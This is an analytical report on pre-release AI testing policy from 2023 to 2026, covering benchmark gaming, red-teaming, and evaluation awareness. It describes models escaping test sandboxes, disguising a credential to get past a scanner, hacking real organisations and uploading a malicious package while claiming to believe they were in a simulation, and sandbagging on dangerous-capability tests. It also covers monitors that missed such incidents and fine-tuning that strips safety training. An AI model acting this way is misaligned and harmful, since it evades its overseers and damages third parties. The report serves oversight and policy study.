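Their data on who writes benchmarks show how far the field has moved from the contests that NIST ran for DARPA. Industry employed 43.9% of the authors, universities 39.0% and governments 0.4%. Industry's share was 64.5% for benchmarks that were new in 2025 and used by Western developers. Companies now help to write many of the tests they run and report, though industry researchers can write good benchmarks.

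Outsiders also have trouble checking the results that companies do publish. In an analysis cited by Eriksson and colleagues, Anka Reuel and colleagues found that only four of 24 prominent language-model benchmarks came with the scripts needed to reproduce the results. In October 2024, another group of researchers found that developers had reported how far the test questions overlapped with the training data for only nine of 30 models.

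The policies of 2023 did little about this. The White House commitments did not say which safety evaluations companies had to run or how much detail to publish, and the October order required companies to send their red-team results to the government. The EU code is stricter because it names four risks that companies must assess.

### Leaderboards, Llama 4 and FrontierMath

According to Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. There was evidence of this in AI by 2023. Eriksson and colleagues describe how Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor tested GPT-4 on problems from Codeforces, a website for programming contests. GPT-4 regularly solved easy problems added to the site before 5 September 2021, but none of the easy problems added later. Its training data probably included the older problems and their answers.

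Chatbot Arena, launched in 2023, looked like a solution because its questions change constantly. A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site turns the votes into a rating that accounts for the strength of each model's opponents.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) studied two million Chatbot Arena contests covering 243 models and found that the site let a few developers test many versions of a model privately and publish only the best score. Meta had up to 27 private versions on the site in one month before it released Llama 4. If 27 versions were equally good and their ratings differed only by chance, the highest rating would on average be about two standard deviations above the true value. Real versions differ in quality, so part of such a gain would be real, but the published score would still tend to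 overstate the model's quality.

The large developers also got more of the visitors' prompts and votes. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of the data and Google 19.2%, while 83 models with downloadable weights together received 29.7%. In an experiment, increasing the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70% raised its win rate on a related test from 23.5% to 49.9%. This shows that training on Arena data can raise scores, but not that OpenAI or Google used the data that way.

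Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the site, and they disclosed this conflict of interest. *The Leaderboard Illusion* recommended that the site ban developers from withdrawing scores and limit private versions to about three at a time. LMArena, which runs the site, thanked the researchers in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* and said it planned improvements.

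LMArena had already changed its rules because of Llama 4. Meta had entered a version customised to please human voters, and LMArena said that Meta "should have made it clearer" that the model was customised (quoted in Willison, 2025). Yann LeCun was Meta's chief AI scientist at the time. The Decoder reported that when he left the company, he told the Financial Times that the Llama 4 results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks.

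OpenAI's undisclosed funding of FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI, made its o3 model's score hard to trust, though there is no evidence of cheating. OpenAI announced in December 2024 that o3 had scored just over 25%, while earlier models had scored less than 2%. Fortune (2025) later reported that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark and that its contract had kept Epoch from saying so. Some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about the funding.

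OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and their solutions. Epoch's associate director, Tamay Besiroglu, wrote in *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* that the company had agreed verbally not to train on them, and that Epoch kept a separate set that OpenAI had not seen. But Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, described that set as one "we are developing". Glazer believed OpenAI's figure but said Epoch could not vouch for it until it had run its own test, according to The Decoder. Epoch promised in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* to tell future contributors about industry funding and data access before they took part.

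*The Benchmark Trap* concludes that such behaviour "invalidates the very idea of AI evaluation". That conclusion is too strong, because a test that OpenAI had not seen could have confirmed or refuted the score. The case does show why a regulator should want such a test before relying on a company's score.

No government relied on Chatbot Arena or FrontierMath to decide whether a model was safe. In a dangerous capability evaluation, a company that wants to release its model benefits from a low score rather than a high one. In a 2024 experiment cited by Eriksson and colleagues, van der Weij and colleagues got GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus to do badly on tests of dangerous knowledge while doing as well as before on harmless ones. A developer could do the same to avoid regulation, a practice known as sandbagging. Shevlane and colleagues had warned in 2023 that developers might train models to pass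 the tests, but neither the White House commitments nor the October order set rules against it.

### Red-teaming without agreed rules

The October order defined red-teaming so broadly that very different exercises would qualify. In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Michael Feffer and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University examined what companies had done under that name, using public reports on six exercises: Microsoft's on Bing Chat, OpenAI's on GPT-4, DeepMind's on the Gopher chatbot, Anthropic's on two generations of Claude, and the public contest at DEF CON.

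The red-teaming exercises had little in common. Some targeted a particular danger, such as a threat to national security, but more targeted harmful behaviour in general. The testers were experts, members of the public or other language models. Experts sometimes worked with a model for six or seven months, while members of the public spent about 30 to 50 minutes on a task and tended to choose attacks that worked quickly. The organisers published examples of harmful behaviour for only half of the exercises, and none published the full cost.

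Every red-teaming exercise that Feffer and colleagues reviewed found problems, and none led to a decision not to release the model. However, they searched public reports and news stories, so they could easily have missed a model that a company quietly abandoned after testing. They also thought the outcome could depend on whether the testers were employees or outsiders, because employees might never recommend blocking a release and outsiders who did would usually have no power to enforce it.

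Research papers were just as varied. Of the 104 that Feffer and colleagues reviewed, 69 dealt only with harms whose definition people dispute, such as hate speech, and 19 dealt only with harms that nearly everyone would want to prevent, such as leaking private data. Feffer and colleagues thought researchers were spending too much effort on disputed harms, since some of the content involved is acceptable in the right context.

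They concluded that using red-teaming to answer every worry about safety "verges on security theater", meaning measures that reassure people without protecting them much. But they still wanted companies to do it, because in all six cases it had revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic tests seemed to have missed. They proposed questions for organisers to answer before, during and after an exercise. Before starting, for example, organisers should say which version of the model they will test, what threat they have in mind and what would count as success.

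In 2023 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, acknowledged "a lack of clarity on how to define 'AI red teaming'". The Biden administration partly acknowledged it too, by telling NIST to write guidance. Officials thus made red-teaming a main part of their policy while knowing that nobody had agreed on how to do it. Three years later governments still had no common method, and the best-practice guide from NAAIMES, the network of government evaluators, did not cover red-teaming.

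### What a clean result can rule out

Even a well-run test may prove little when it finds nothing. Suppose testers try 1,000 times to make a model do something forbidden and never succeed. If each try is independent and succeeds with probability p, the chance of such a clean result is

(1 − p)^1000

This chance falls to 5% when p is about 0.003, so at 95% confidence the result is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 0.3%. The rule of three approximates this upper limit by dividing 3 by the number of clean trials. If a popular chatbot received a million requests of this kind a day, a failure rate of 0.3% would mean 3,000 failures.

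Attackers can also keep trying. If each attempt independently has a 2% chance of success, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has about an 87% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.98^100).

The table combines the two calculations. The last column assumes the true failure rate is the highest the test could not rule out.

| Clean trials | Highest failure rate still compatible, at 95% confidence | Chance of at least one success in 100 further tries at that rate |
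|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 95% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 26% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 3% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0003% | 0.03% |

To show that a failure happens less than once in a million tries, testers would need about three million trials with no failures. This fits Kaur's finding that current benchmarks are several orders of magnitude too small to test for rare, catastrophic harms.

Real attempts are not independent, which can make the risk higher or lower. A thousand variations on one idea give much less evidence than a thousand different prompts, so the true failure rate could be above 0.3%. An attacker who learns from each failure may succeed more than 87% of the time. But if a model has a few fixed weaknesses and the attacker keeps missing them, another hundred similar tries may achieve nothing.

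The calculation also applies only to attempts like those in the test, which is why elicitation matters so much. Suppose plain requests succeed once in 10,000 tries, while a skilled attacker succeeds once in 50. A test of 1,000 plain requests would find no successes about 90% of the time, but the skilled attacker would have an 87% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 tries. Adding more plain requests would give a more precise estimate of how often plain requests succeed, not of how often skilled attacks do. In this example, the testers would learn more from a few hundred skilled attempts.

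Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* explains that small choices can change a result. The wording of the prompt and mistakes in running the test can both affect a score, which makes any two scores difficult to compare, including scores on tests for dangerous abilities.

By 2023, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind had already warned about the limits of their own red-teaming. But neither the White House commitments nor the October executive order specified how many attempts testers should make or how hard they should try. A company could report that its testers found no problems without saying whether they had made 100 careless attempts or 10,000 skilled ones.

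### Models that suspect a test

Benchmarking has always assumed that a system works the same way whether or not anyone is measuring it. That assumption held for the speech recognisers that NIST scored in the 1980s, which could not detect that they were being tested. It no longer holds for recent language models, because they often recognise tests.

In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute described an alignment test of a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2, one of Anthropic's strongest models. In 96% of cases, the model considered that it might be in such a test. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Anthropic had also seen the model voice this suspicion more often than other recent Claude models. The company said this made the model's real-world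 behaviour harder to predict.

The 96% comes from one model in one kind of test, and a model may consider the possibility that it is being tested without believing it. Evaluation awareness also matters less for some tests than for others. A model that recognizes a mathematics exam still has to solve the problems. In an alignment evaluation, testers want to know what the model would do if nobody were testing it, so evaluation awareness affects the behavior they are trying to measure.

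Extra trials do not solve this. A million clean results show precisely how the model behaves when it suspects a test, but they may not show how it behaves otherwise. Evaluators can look for signs of suspicion in the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. But the institute found that models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, and that no other method could yet fully replace reading it.

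Of these faults, evaluation awareness best fits the claim that policymakers left out a known problem. Shevlane and colleagues had warned of it two months before the White House published its list of subjects for testing, and the list did not include a model's awareness of its own situation. At the time, the problem was more a prediction about future models than a fault anyone had measured, which may explain the omission.

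### Can methods for measuring capability measure safety?

Most of the criticism so far is about tests that people could improve. Lotfi, Iranmanesh and colleagues (2026) raise a deeper doubt in the position paper *There Are Futures That Benchmark-Driven AI Cannot See*. They accept that benchmarks worked very well for making AI more capable, but doubt that the same approach will make it safe, because success means something different for each goal.

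Capability tests usually have a right answer that exists before the test. A photograph either contains a bird or it doesn't, and the rules of Go are fixed before the game begins. Over several decades, systems with better scores also tended to be more useful, which gave researchers reason to trust the scores. To test safety, people first have to agree on what they want, and they often disagree. Statisticians have shown that some reasonable definitions of fairness cannot all be satisfied at once. Lotfi and colleagues argue that nobody has yet shown that better scores on alignment or safety benchmarks correlate with real progress towards those goals. If researchers optimise the scores without that evidence, they may settle on whichever definition became popular first.

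Lotfi and colleagues also worry about the ideas that benchmarks discourage. Neural networks survived their years out of favour because a few researchers persisted. The mathematics behind the usual way of training them appeared in a 1970 Finnish master's thesis about rounding errors, and nobody could have written a benchmark to find it. Lotfi and colleagues think safety may depend on ideas that look equally unpromising now, so they want conferences and funders to support some work that current benchmarks cannot judge. They add that assumptions about evaluation become much harder to change once written into law.

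Critics who argue that benchmarks lead researchers to abandon ideas concede that nobody can count the ideas lost. They compare the case to protecting species without knowing which will turn out to be useful. This comparison supports funding a variety of research, but it does not show that any particular safety benchmark is misleading.

Others think safety needs more measurement. Ren and colleagues wanted empirical measurement to replace the theoretical work that had guided much of alignment research, even though their own study had shown that many safety benchmarks were poor. Lotfi and colleagues agree that new measures are necessary, but think researchers should check them before using them to judge which work succeeds. They therefore disagree mainly about timing. Waiting for better measures is also risky for a regulator that has to decide now whether a company may release a model.

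Their argument is convincing for qualities such as fairness and alignment, but weaker for dangerous capabilities, where there often is a right answer. Whether a model completes the British institute's simulated 32-step attack on a computer network doesn't depend on the evaluators' ethical views. People still have to decide how much of such an ability is acceptable, but that decision sets the threshold and doesn't change what the test measures. Most of the subjects the White House chose in 2023, such as cyber-attack and self-replication, were capabilities of this kind.

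### How evaluators have responded

Evaluators have responded with better elicitation, tests that developers cannot see in advance, and fuller reports. METR and UK AISI have both published guidance on elicitation. Better elicitation makes testers less likely to miss an ability, but no amount of effort can prove that a more skilled person would also have failed to find it.

When test questions are kept secret, as some of Epoch's are, outsiders have to trust whoever keeps them and can't check them for mistakes. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) examines the risks of private evaluators, which hide some or all of their testing process. A government could hold the questions itself, as NIST once held its speech recordings, and let independent experts inspect them in confidence.

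Several proposals now call for better reports. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) cites STREAM, a 2025 standard by Tegan McCaslin and colleagues for reporting tests of chemical and biological risks. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026) proposes that a leading AI conference require evidence for published claims that a powerful model is safe. It lists the material others would need to check five types of claim, and it covers red-teaming summaries as well as benchmark results. But a conference can enforce such a rule only for the papers it publishes, and companies announce many of their results elsewhere.

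*Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) proposes replacing a single safety score with a table of how often a model behaves safely on each benchmark in each set-up, such as answering directly or working with other models. With this table, a company could no longer report only the set-up in which its model scores best.

*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) recommends that benchmark makers explain how their test relates to a real danger and apply explicit safety margins when they use its results to estimate real-world risk. Engineers similarly design bridges to carry more than the heaviest expected load. California and New York leave the size of the margin for AI to the developer.

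## What testing a model before release leaves out, 2023 to 2026

Even a pre-release test with none of the usual flaws of benchmarks and red-teaming would miss a good deal. It covers one version of a model, in a setting built by testers, shortly before the company wants to sell it. By then the model may have been running for months in training, in other tests and on the company's own work. After release, customers connect it to new software and use it for purposes the testers never considered. Some of the model's effects, such as those on wages, never appear in its answers.

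### Company use before release

AI companies use new models internally before they sell them. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes giving limited internal access to a model built to work alone for very long periods. Staff then saw it misbehave in ways the company's existing tests had not caught.

In one case, the model was working on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told it to report its results only on Slack, an internal messaging service, but under the contest's rules, entries go on GitHub, a public code site. Earlier models had given up when they reached the limits of their sandbox, the closed-off environment in which they run. This one spent an hour looking for a weakness, found one and posted its entry. OpenAI soon withdrew the entry, but other contestants had already copied its method,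 including Claude Opus 4.7, an Anthropic model that another company was testing on the same contest.

In another case, the model tried to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem it was supposed to solve itself. When a scanner blocked its login credential, it disguised the credential and told the user it was doing so to get past the scanner. A safeguard that checked one action at a time could have allowed each step.

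Long jobs also give a model more chances to do something wrong. If a model takes a serious unauthorised step once in every 10,000 actions, the chance of seeing one is about 0.2% in a test of 20 actions, but about 39% in a job of 5,000 actions (1 − 0.9999^5000). This calculation assumes that each action is independent, so it may understate the risk from a persistent model, which may try harder after each refusal.

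OpenAI paused access and turned the failures into new tests. It also trained the model to remember instructions during long jobs and added a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions and can stop the work. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier cases, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and the company judged the missed ones to be of low severity. It then restored limited access.

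OpenAI dealt with the problem before customers had the model, which is how a staged rollout should work. But a policy that relies on testing before release would not have required OpenAI to do so, since it was not releasing the model. Biden's October 2023 order also covered earlier stages, including training plans and the protection of model weights, but its security concern at these stages was mainly theft. It paid much less attention to what a model might do while only the company had it.

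Officials had a fuller approach available in May 2023, when Shevlane and colleagues proposed tests and possible pauses during training. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* reports that company frameworks usually include tests during training and after release, as well as conditions for halting development. Governments probably put off dealing with companies' internal use of models because the danger seemed distant. ARC had found the GPT-4 versions it tested ineffective at copying themselves, so few people in 2023 expected a model to cause damage from inside a company. That was a reasonable excuse at the time, but it became weaker as companies built agents that could work for days.

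### When the test does the damage

In July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models got into other organisations' computer systems during cybersecurity tests. In each test, the model had to retrieve secret information from a target machine. According to its instructions, it had no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had left it connected. One outside partner had built all four tests. The models ran without their usual safeguards against hacking, as is normal when testers want to measure a model's full ability.

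Claude Mythos 5 caused the incident that worried Anthropic most. It uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library that supplies most Python software, and 15 real systems installed it. The model then used credentials from one of those systems to enter a security company's database. Another model attacked a real company whose name resembled its fictional target's. A third broke into a company's application after scanning about 9,000 targets, and stopped when it concluded the system was real. According to Fortune (2026), none of the organisations affected in the first three incidents had noticed the intrusions before Anthropic told them.

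Anthropic at first called these incidents operational failures, because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. It later concluded that the models had been interpreting the evidence in whatever way let them continue. Researchers reran parts of the Mythos 5 transcript with clearer signs that the internet was real. The model acknowledged a greater chance of doing harm but mostly continued, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. It used the supposed test as an excuse to behave worse, whereas the usual concern about evaluation awareness is that a model will behave better when it suspects a test.

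A release check could not have prevented this harm, because it happened during the tests that would inform such a check. Stricter requirements might even have led to more of these tests. But the transcripts did contain evidence that could have informed a release decision, if anyone had looked for it. The usual score records only whether the model found the secret, not what it damaged while looking. Anthropic found the first three incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts. It didn't find the fourth, from January, until August, while gathering records for METR.

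A much wider search covered 481 million transcripts. A first scan selected 9.2 million of them for Claude to review more closely, and the search found no further cases as severe. Anthropic's pre-release audits had given no warning of misalignment this serious, partly because they had never included a cybersecurity exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality.

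Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) mentions that Mythos 5 also took unauthorised actions on the live internet during a test by the UK AI Security Institute. Testers would therefore still need to contain the model if governments ran the tests instead of companies.

Milder cases came to light in October. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) sorts them into four kinds:

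- running commands on a server through a basic software flaw;
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website;
- getting around a fee or access token to reach data;
- using link-shortening services to evade the limits on Claude's own browsing tool.

Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reported that Anthropic judged the real-world impact to be minimal but cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

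OpenAI had a similar failure during training. According to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), on 20 September an agent practising web searches on a stored copy of the web found a gap in the network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. In its safety case for the training run, OpenAI had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded.

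OpenAI stopped the run, then extended the halt to all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. OpenAI's November account of how it manages risk dates the pause from 20 September to 1 October. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) describes it as the company's second halt in three months. The pause became public just after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had gone beyond their instructions on federal websites during the summer. In one case, agents took freely available information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere on the internet.

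The agent that reached the chatbot was still in training, so a release test was not yet due. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* points out that models in development may not have completed their safety training. OpenAI had its strongest models attack its own containment, and they found ways to escape from hardened virtual machines, reach the internet and communicate between tasks that should have been isolated. Because the models had a defined boundary to attack, this exercise was much closer to security red-teaming than the labs' early work with prompts was. KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reported in October that OpenAI had restarted reinforcement learning and internal use.

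Medicine has rules for this stage because a trial can injure participants. Before an American company first gives a new drug to volunteers, it must send its plan and earlier results to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). It must then normally wait 30 days, during which the agency can stop the trial. An ethics board must also approve the study.

The AI policies of 2023 did not require companies to contain the models they tested. The White House wanted companies to test whether models could copy themselves, but did not ask them to show that a model with this ability would stay inside the test environment. Of all the gaps, this one looks most like an oversight, because officials had already identified the danger and Anthropic's framework had already borrowed the idea of containment levels from biological laboratories. Few people noticed the gap, perhaps because the models of the time were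 too weak for it to matter much.

### After release

Once a model is released, its users can change what it can do. They can give it a browser, a company's files or permission to spend money. They can also fine-tune it, which means training it further on their own examples. In October 2023, the month of Biden's executive order on AI, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues showed that fine-tuning on ten harmful examples could undo much of the safety training of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. This cost less than $0.20 through OpenAI's fine-tuning service.

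OpenAI could respond by screening the examples that customers submit. A developer that publishes its model's weights cannot do this, because anyone with suitable computers can retrain the model privately. That autumn, another group spent less than $200 to remove the safety training from a version of Meta's Llama 2. The developer also cannot recall copies that people have downloaded, as it could withdraw a model that runs only on its own servers. If an open model refuses a request in a pre-release test, the result therefore applies only to the version tested, which a user can replace within days.

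In their 2024 essay *AI safety is not a model property*, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that safety depends on the context in which a model is used. For example, a model might write a persuasive email asking customers to follow a link. The same email can be marketing or an attempt to steal passwords, depending on who sends it and where the link leads, and the model usually has no information about either. Training it to refuse all such requests would block honest users without stopping a criminal, who could describe the job differently.

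They concluded that defences against misuse should mostly sit outside the model, for instance in email filters. They also wanted testers to measure marginal risk, the danger a model adds to what people can already do with existing tools. *The Law of Evaluation* (Ho, Martin and Tagal, 2026) discusses a RAND study from October 2023 that took this approach. The study compared plans for biological attacks written with a language model's help to plans written using only the internet, and found no gain in viability. That result applies to the models of 2023, but the study's design is still useful because testers cannot tell from a model's answers alone how much they add to what a search engine provides.

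Their argument is weaker for abilities that are largely self-contained. A phishing email needs a sender, a list of victims and a fake website, whereas an agent that can find a flaw in a network, exploit it and move on to the next machine can carry out most of the attack itself. The UK institute's simulated 32-step intrusion measures this kind of ability. The harm still depends on how well the target defends itself and on who has access to the agent, but the ability comes mostly from the model and the tools that come with it, so it is useful to learn about it before release.

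The Claude incidents suggest that a product's safety depends heavily on both the model and the software around it. When Anthropic checked its safeguards against the three main incidents, it found that the classifiers it ships with Claude Fable 5, which screen for hacking, would have blocked all of them. Anthropic also put several models through the same simulated version of the Mythos 5 exercise. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic is cautious about these rates because the newer models acted harmfully only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated.

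Safety is best understood as a property of a model in a particular setting. A test can compare several models in one setting, or one model across several settings, but its result does not necessarily apply to other settings. Narayanan and Kapoor argue well against certifying a model as "safe" in general, but their argument is not a good reason to skip testing for a specific dangerous ability.

Companies have tried to make tests more like real use. In June 2026, OpenAI described "Deployment Simulation", in which a new model continues conversations taken from real use of earlier models. Before releasing GPT-5.4 Thinking, the company recorded predictions of how often 20 kinds of unwanted behaviour would occur, to compare with what happened after release. Realistic conversations also seemed to make the model much less likely to identify them as tests. But the method can represent only problems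 that are common enough in current use, so it provides little evidence about rare disasters or uses that nobody has invented yet.

Policymakers knew in 2023 that risks would continue after release. The White House commitments included ways for outsiders to report flaws in released systems, and both American lists of topics for testing included tool use. In the October order, Biden gave the Commerce Department 270 days to consult the public and report on models with widely available weights. In its July 2024 report, the department recommended monitoring the risks and did not call for immediate restrictions.

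### Effects that never appear in a model's answers

Testing a finished model does not show how the people who helped make it were treated. TIME reported in January 2023 that workers in Kenya had earned less than $2 an hour labelling descriptions of violence and sexual abuse, so that OpenAI could build a filter for such text. The filter made ChatGPT's answers less toxic, which probably improved its test results.

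Discrimination depends partly on how an organisation uses a model. An employer may use one to rank job applicants, let staff overrule the ranking for only some of them, and never tell rejected applicants that a model was involved. Testers can check whether the model ranks matched applications differently, but not how managers will use the rankings. Concentration of power is even harder to test for. A few companies could control services that everybody else depends on, even if a model refused every dangerous request.

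In a July 2023 editorial in Science, *AI safety on whose terms?*, the philosopher Seth Lazar and the sociologist Alondra Nelson objected to treating safety as a mainly technical problem. They argued that no group of experts, and certainly not technologists alone, should decide which risks count, which harms matter and which values a safe system should follow. That same month, the White House settled its commitments with seven companies. Nelson had led the White House science office for part of 2022, when it published the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, so this view was familiar to some in government.

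Red-teaming with members of the public does not answer the objection, because inviting more people to look for faults does not give them a say in which faults are acceptable. *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest* (2025), by researchers at Data and Society, a research institute in New York, with the AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance, draws on conversations with practitioners and observations of events. It asks whose interests an exercise protects, who defines a problem, what happens to the results, and whether the public is being protected or merely used as a resource. At DEF CON, for example, thousands of people helped to look for failures, but the organisers had chosen the challenges and the companies kept control of their products.

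Ho and colleagues, at Stanford, make a more practical case for looking beyond the model. They classify the usual methods as follows:

| Method | Usual stage | Period covered | Breadth | Can show what the system caused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmarking | Before release | Short | Narrow | No |
| Red-teaming | Before release | Short | Medium | No |
| Impact assessment | Before development | Medium | Broad | No |
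| Auditing | After release | Long | Broad | No |

The last column matters because a good system can have disappointing effects. A program may identify diseases accurately in a benchmark and still not reduce misdiagnosis, because doctors ignore it or because it interrupts their work at the wrong moment. To find out whether it helps, a hospital needs to compare a group that uses the program with one that works without it. Such a trial also compares the program with real doctors, who make mistakes and have biases of their own. Ho and colleagues want public bodies to supplement the usual tests with such trials, pilot projects and continuing measurement.

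Ho and colleagues argue that American law already supports much of this. The Government Performance and Results Act of 1993 requires federal agencies to set goals, measure results and explain shortfalls. Guidance from the Biden administration in 2024 and the Trump administration in 2025 tells agencies to test important AI systems in realistic conditions and keep monitoring them in use. Private buyers may have weaker protection. Ho and colleagues describe a law school that nearly signed a licence forbidding any "test or review" of the AI system it was buying, and got the clause removed only in last-minute negotiations.

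NIST tried a broader method in a pilot called Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI. The pilot covered seven applications from five organisations, with 51 red-teamers and 19 field testers who used the applications in realistic ways. The field testers rated one application's risk at 5.00 out of 10, while expert annotators rated it at 3.58. On another, the experts saw more risk than the red-teamers did. Ratings from only one group would have made the results look more settled than they were. NIST planned further rounds, but Ho and colleagues found no public evidence that these were going ahead after the government reorganised its AI testing institute in 2025.

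Continuing evaluation can also become a routine that does not protect people. Under the 1993 act, some agencies learned to set goals they knew they could meet. The Social Security Administration aims to process initial disability claims in 215 days and relies on automation to reduce its backlog, but its plan includes little about how accurate the automated steps are. An agency could therefore meet that target by making faster but worse decisions. Ho and colleagues think evaluators need independence and their own funding, which both company testers and government departments may lack.

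The October 2023 order addressed discrimination and work. It told the Labor Department to write principles for employers and housing officials to issue guidance on tenant screening. These measures were separate from the testing of frontier models and consisted mostly of advice, and Trump revoked the order before much of that advice could become firmer rules. The order also told agencies to promote competition. The question of who should decide which risks are acceptable got much less attention. Officials probably knew about it, given Nelson's public criticism, but negotiating with a few companies was faster than designing a public process.

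### What has to follow from a score

The UK institute found that Claude Mythos completed the simulated network attack in three of ten attempts. Two officials could accept that finding and still disagree about whether to delay the model, limit it to trusted customers or release it with extra monitoring. To choose, they would have to weigh the harm against the model's benefits and decide who should bear the risk. More test runs would make the figure more precise but would not settle that choice.

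Companies have written procedures for deciding whether to go ahead with a model. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025, the Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, recommends safeguards. OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject the recommendations, and a committee of its board oversees the decisions. A model that reaches the "Critical" threshold needs safeguards during development, whether or not the company plans to release it. These are real rules for decisions before release, but the people who make the decisions run the company that would profit from going ahead.

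Drug companies also carry out and pay for most of the tests on their own products, but in the United States they cannot sell a drug without approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Since 1962, the law has required substantial evidence that a drug works before it can go on sale. The FDA can advise on the design of the trials, and its staff examine the data themselves. The agency then decides whether the benefits justify the risks for a stated use, so a poor result can keep a drug off the market even if the company disagrees with it.

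The FDA's approval process does not make drug testing complete. The agency approved the painkiller Vioxx in 1999, and its maker, Merck, withdrew it in 2004 after a longer trial showed that it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes. Drugs are also easier to judge than AI models in one respect, because the FDA approves them for particular conditions and doses. A general-purpose model has no such list of uses, so a regulator would have to choose which dangers could block its release and how to weigh them against thousands of possible benefits. A public decision rule for AI might therefore have to start with a few dangerous abilities, such as help with biological weapons, where people agree more about the harm.

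The Biden administration knowingly postponed a rule connecting test results to government action, since it had called its commitments a bridge to binding rules. The limits of presidential power partly excuse the delay. When American officials forced Anthropic to withdraw two models in 2026, they used export controls, and no published rule connected a test result to that action.

### How defenders of testing reply

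Defenders of the 2023 policies can fairly say that nobody meant testing to work alone. The commitments also covered security, information-sharing and labels for AI-generated content, and the October order dealt with many subjects besides frontier models. But these other measures were weak in 2023, when most were promises or advice. The companies now also say that testing their models is not enough. OpenAI concluded from its trouble with the long-running model that no fixed set of tests can cover every possible behaviour, and that testing must be combined with monitoring and the ability to pause.

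Testing also produced evidence that later rules could use. California legislators had two years of published frameworks and test reports, while officials in 2023 had only a few system cards. The failures of 2026 have also improved the tests. OpenAI found that when its models did better on evaluations built from real incidents, they also behaved more safely in use. It is harder to show that the rules depended on this evidence, because a government could have required incident reports or secure test environments in 2023 without knowing any model's score.

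Since then, governments have begun to cover some of what pre-release testing leaves out. California's law makes large developers assess catastrophic risks from internal use and report critical incidents, and the EU code covers a model's whole life. OpenAI published a governance framework in May 2026 to explain how its practices fit both. After its September pause, OpenAI began to require a review before a model moves from research to staff use, and another before release. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that blocks a model's attempts to escape from a test, ends the task and alerts a person.

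These additions still depend on somebody noticing a problem. One of Anthropic's newer monitors, which reads a model's reasoning after the fact, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because that reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated. Legal definitions can also exclude incidents. California counts a loss of control as a critical incident only if it causes death or injury, so the intrusions of 2026 might not have qualified on that ground.

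Anthropic has given METR access to its transcripts and allowed staff to share confidential information with METR's investigators, initially for eight weeks. This is far more access than ARC had when it tested GPT-4. But METR has this access because Anthropic signed an agreement, whereas an air accident investigator can demand an airline's records without the airline's consent.
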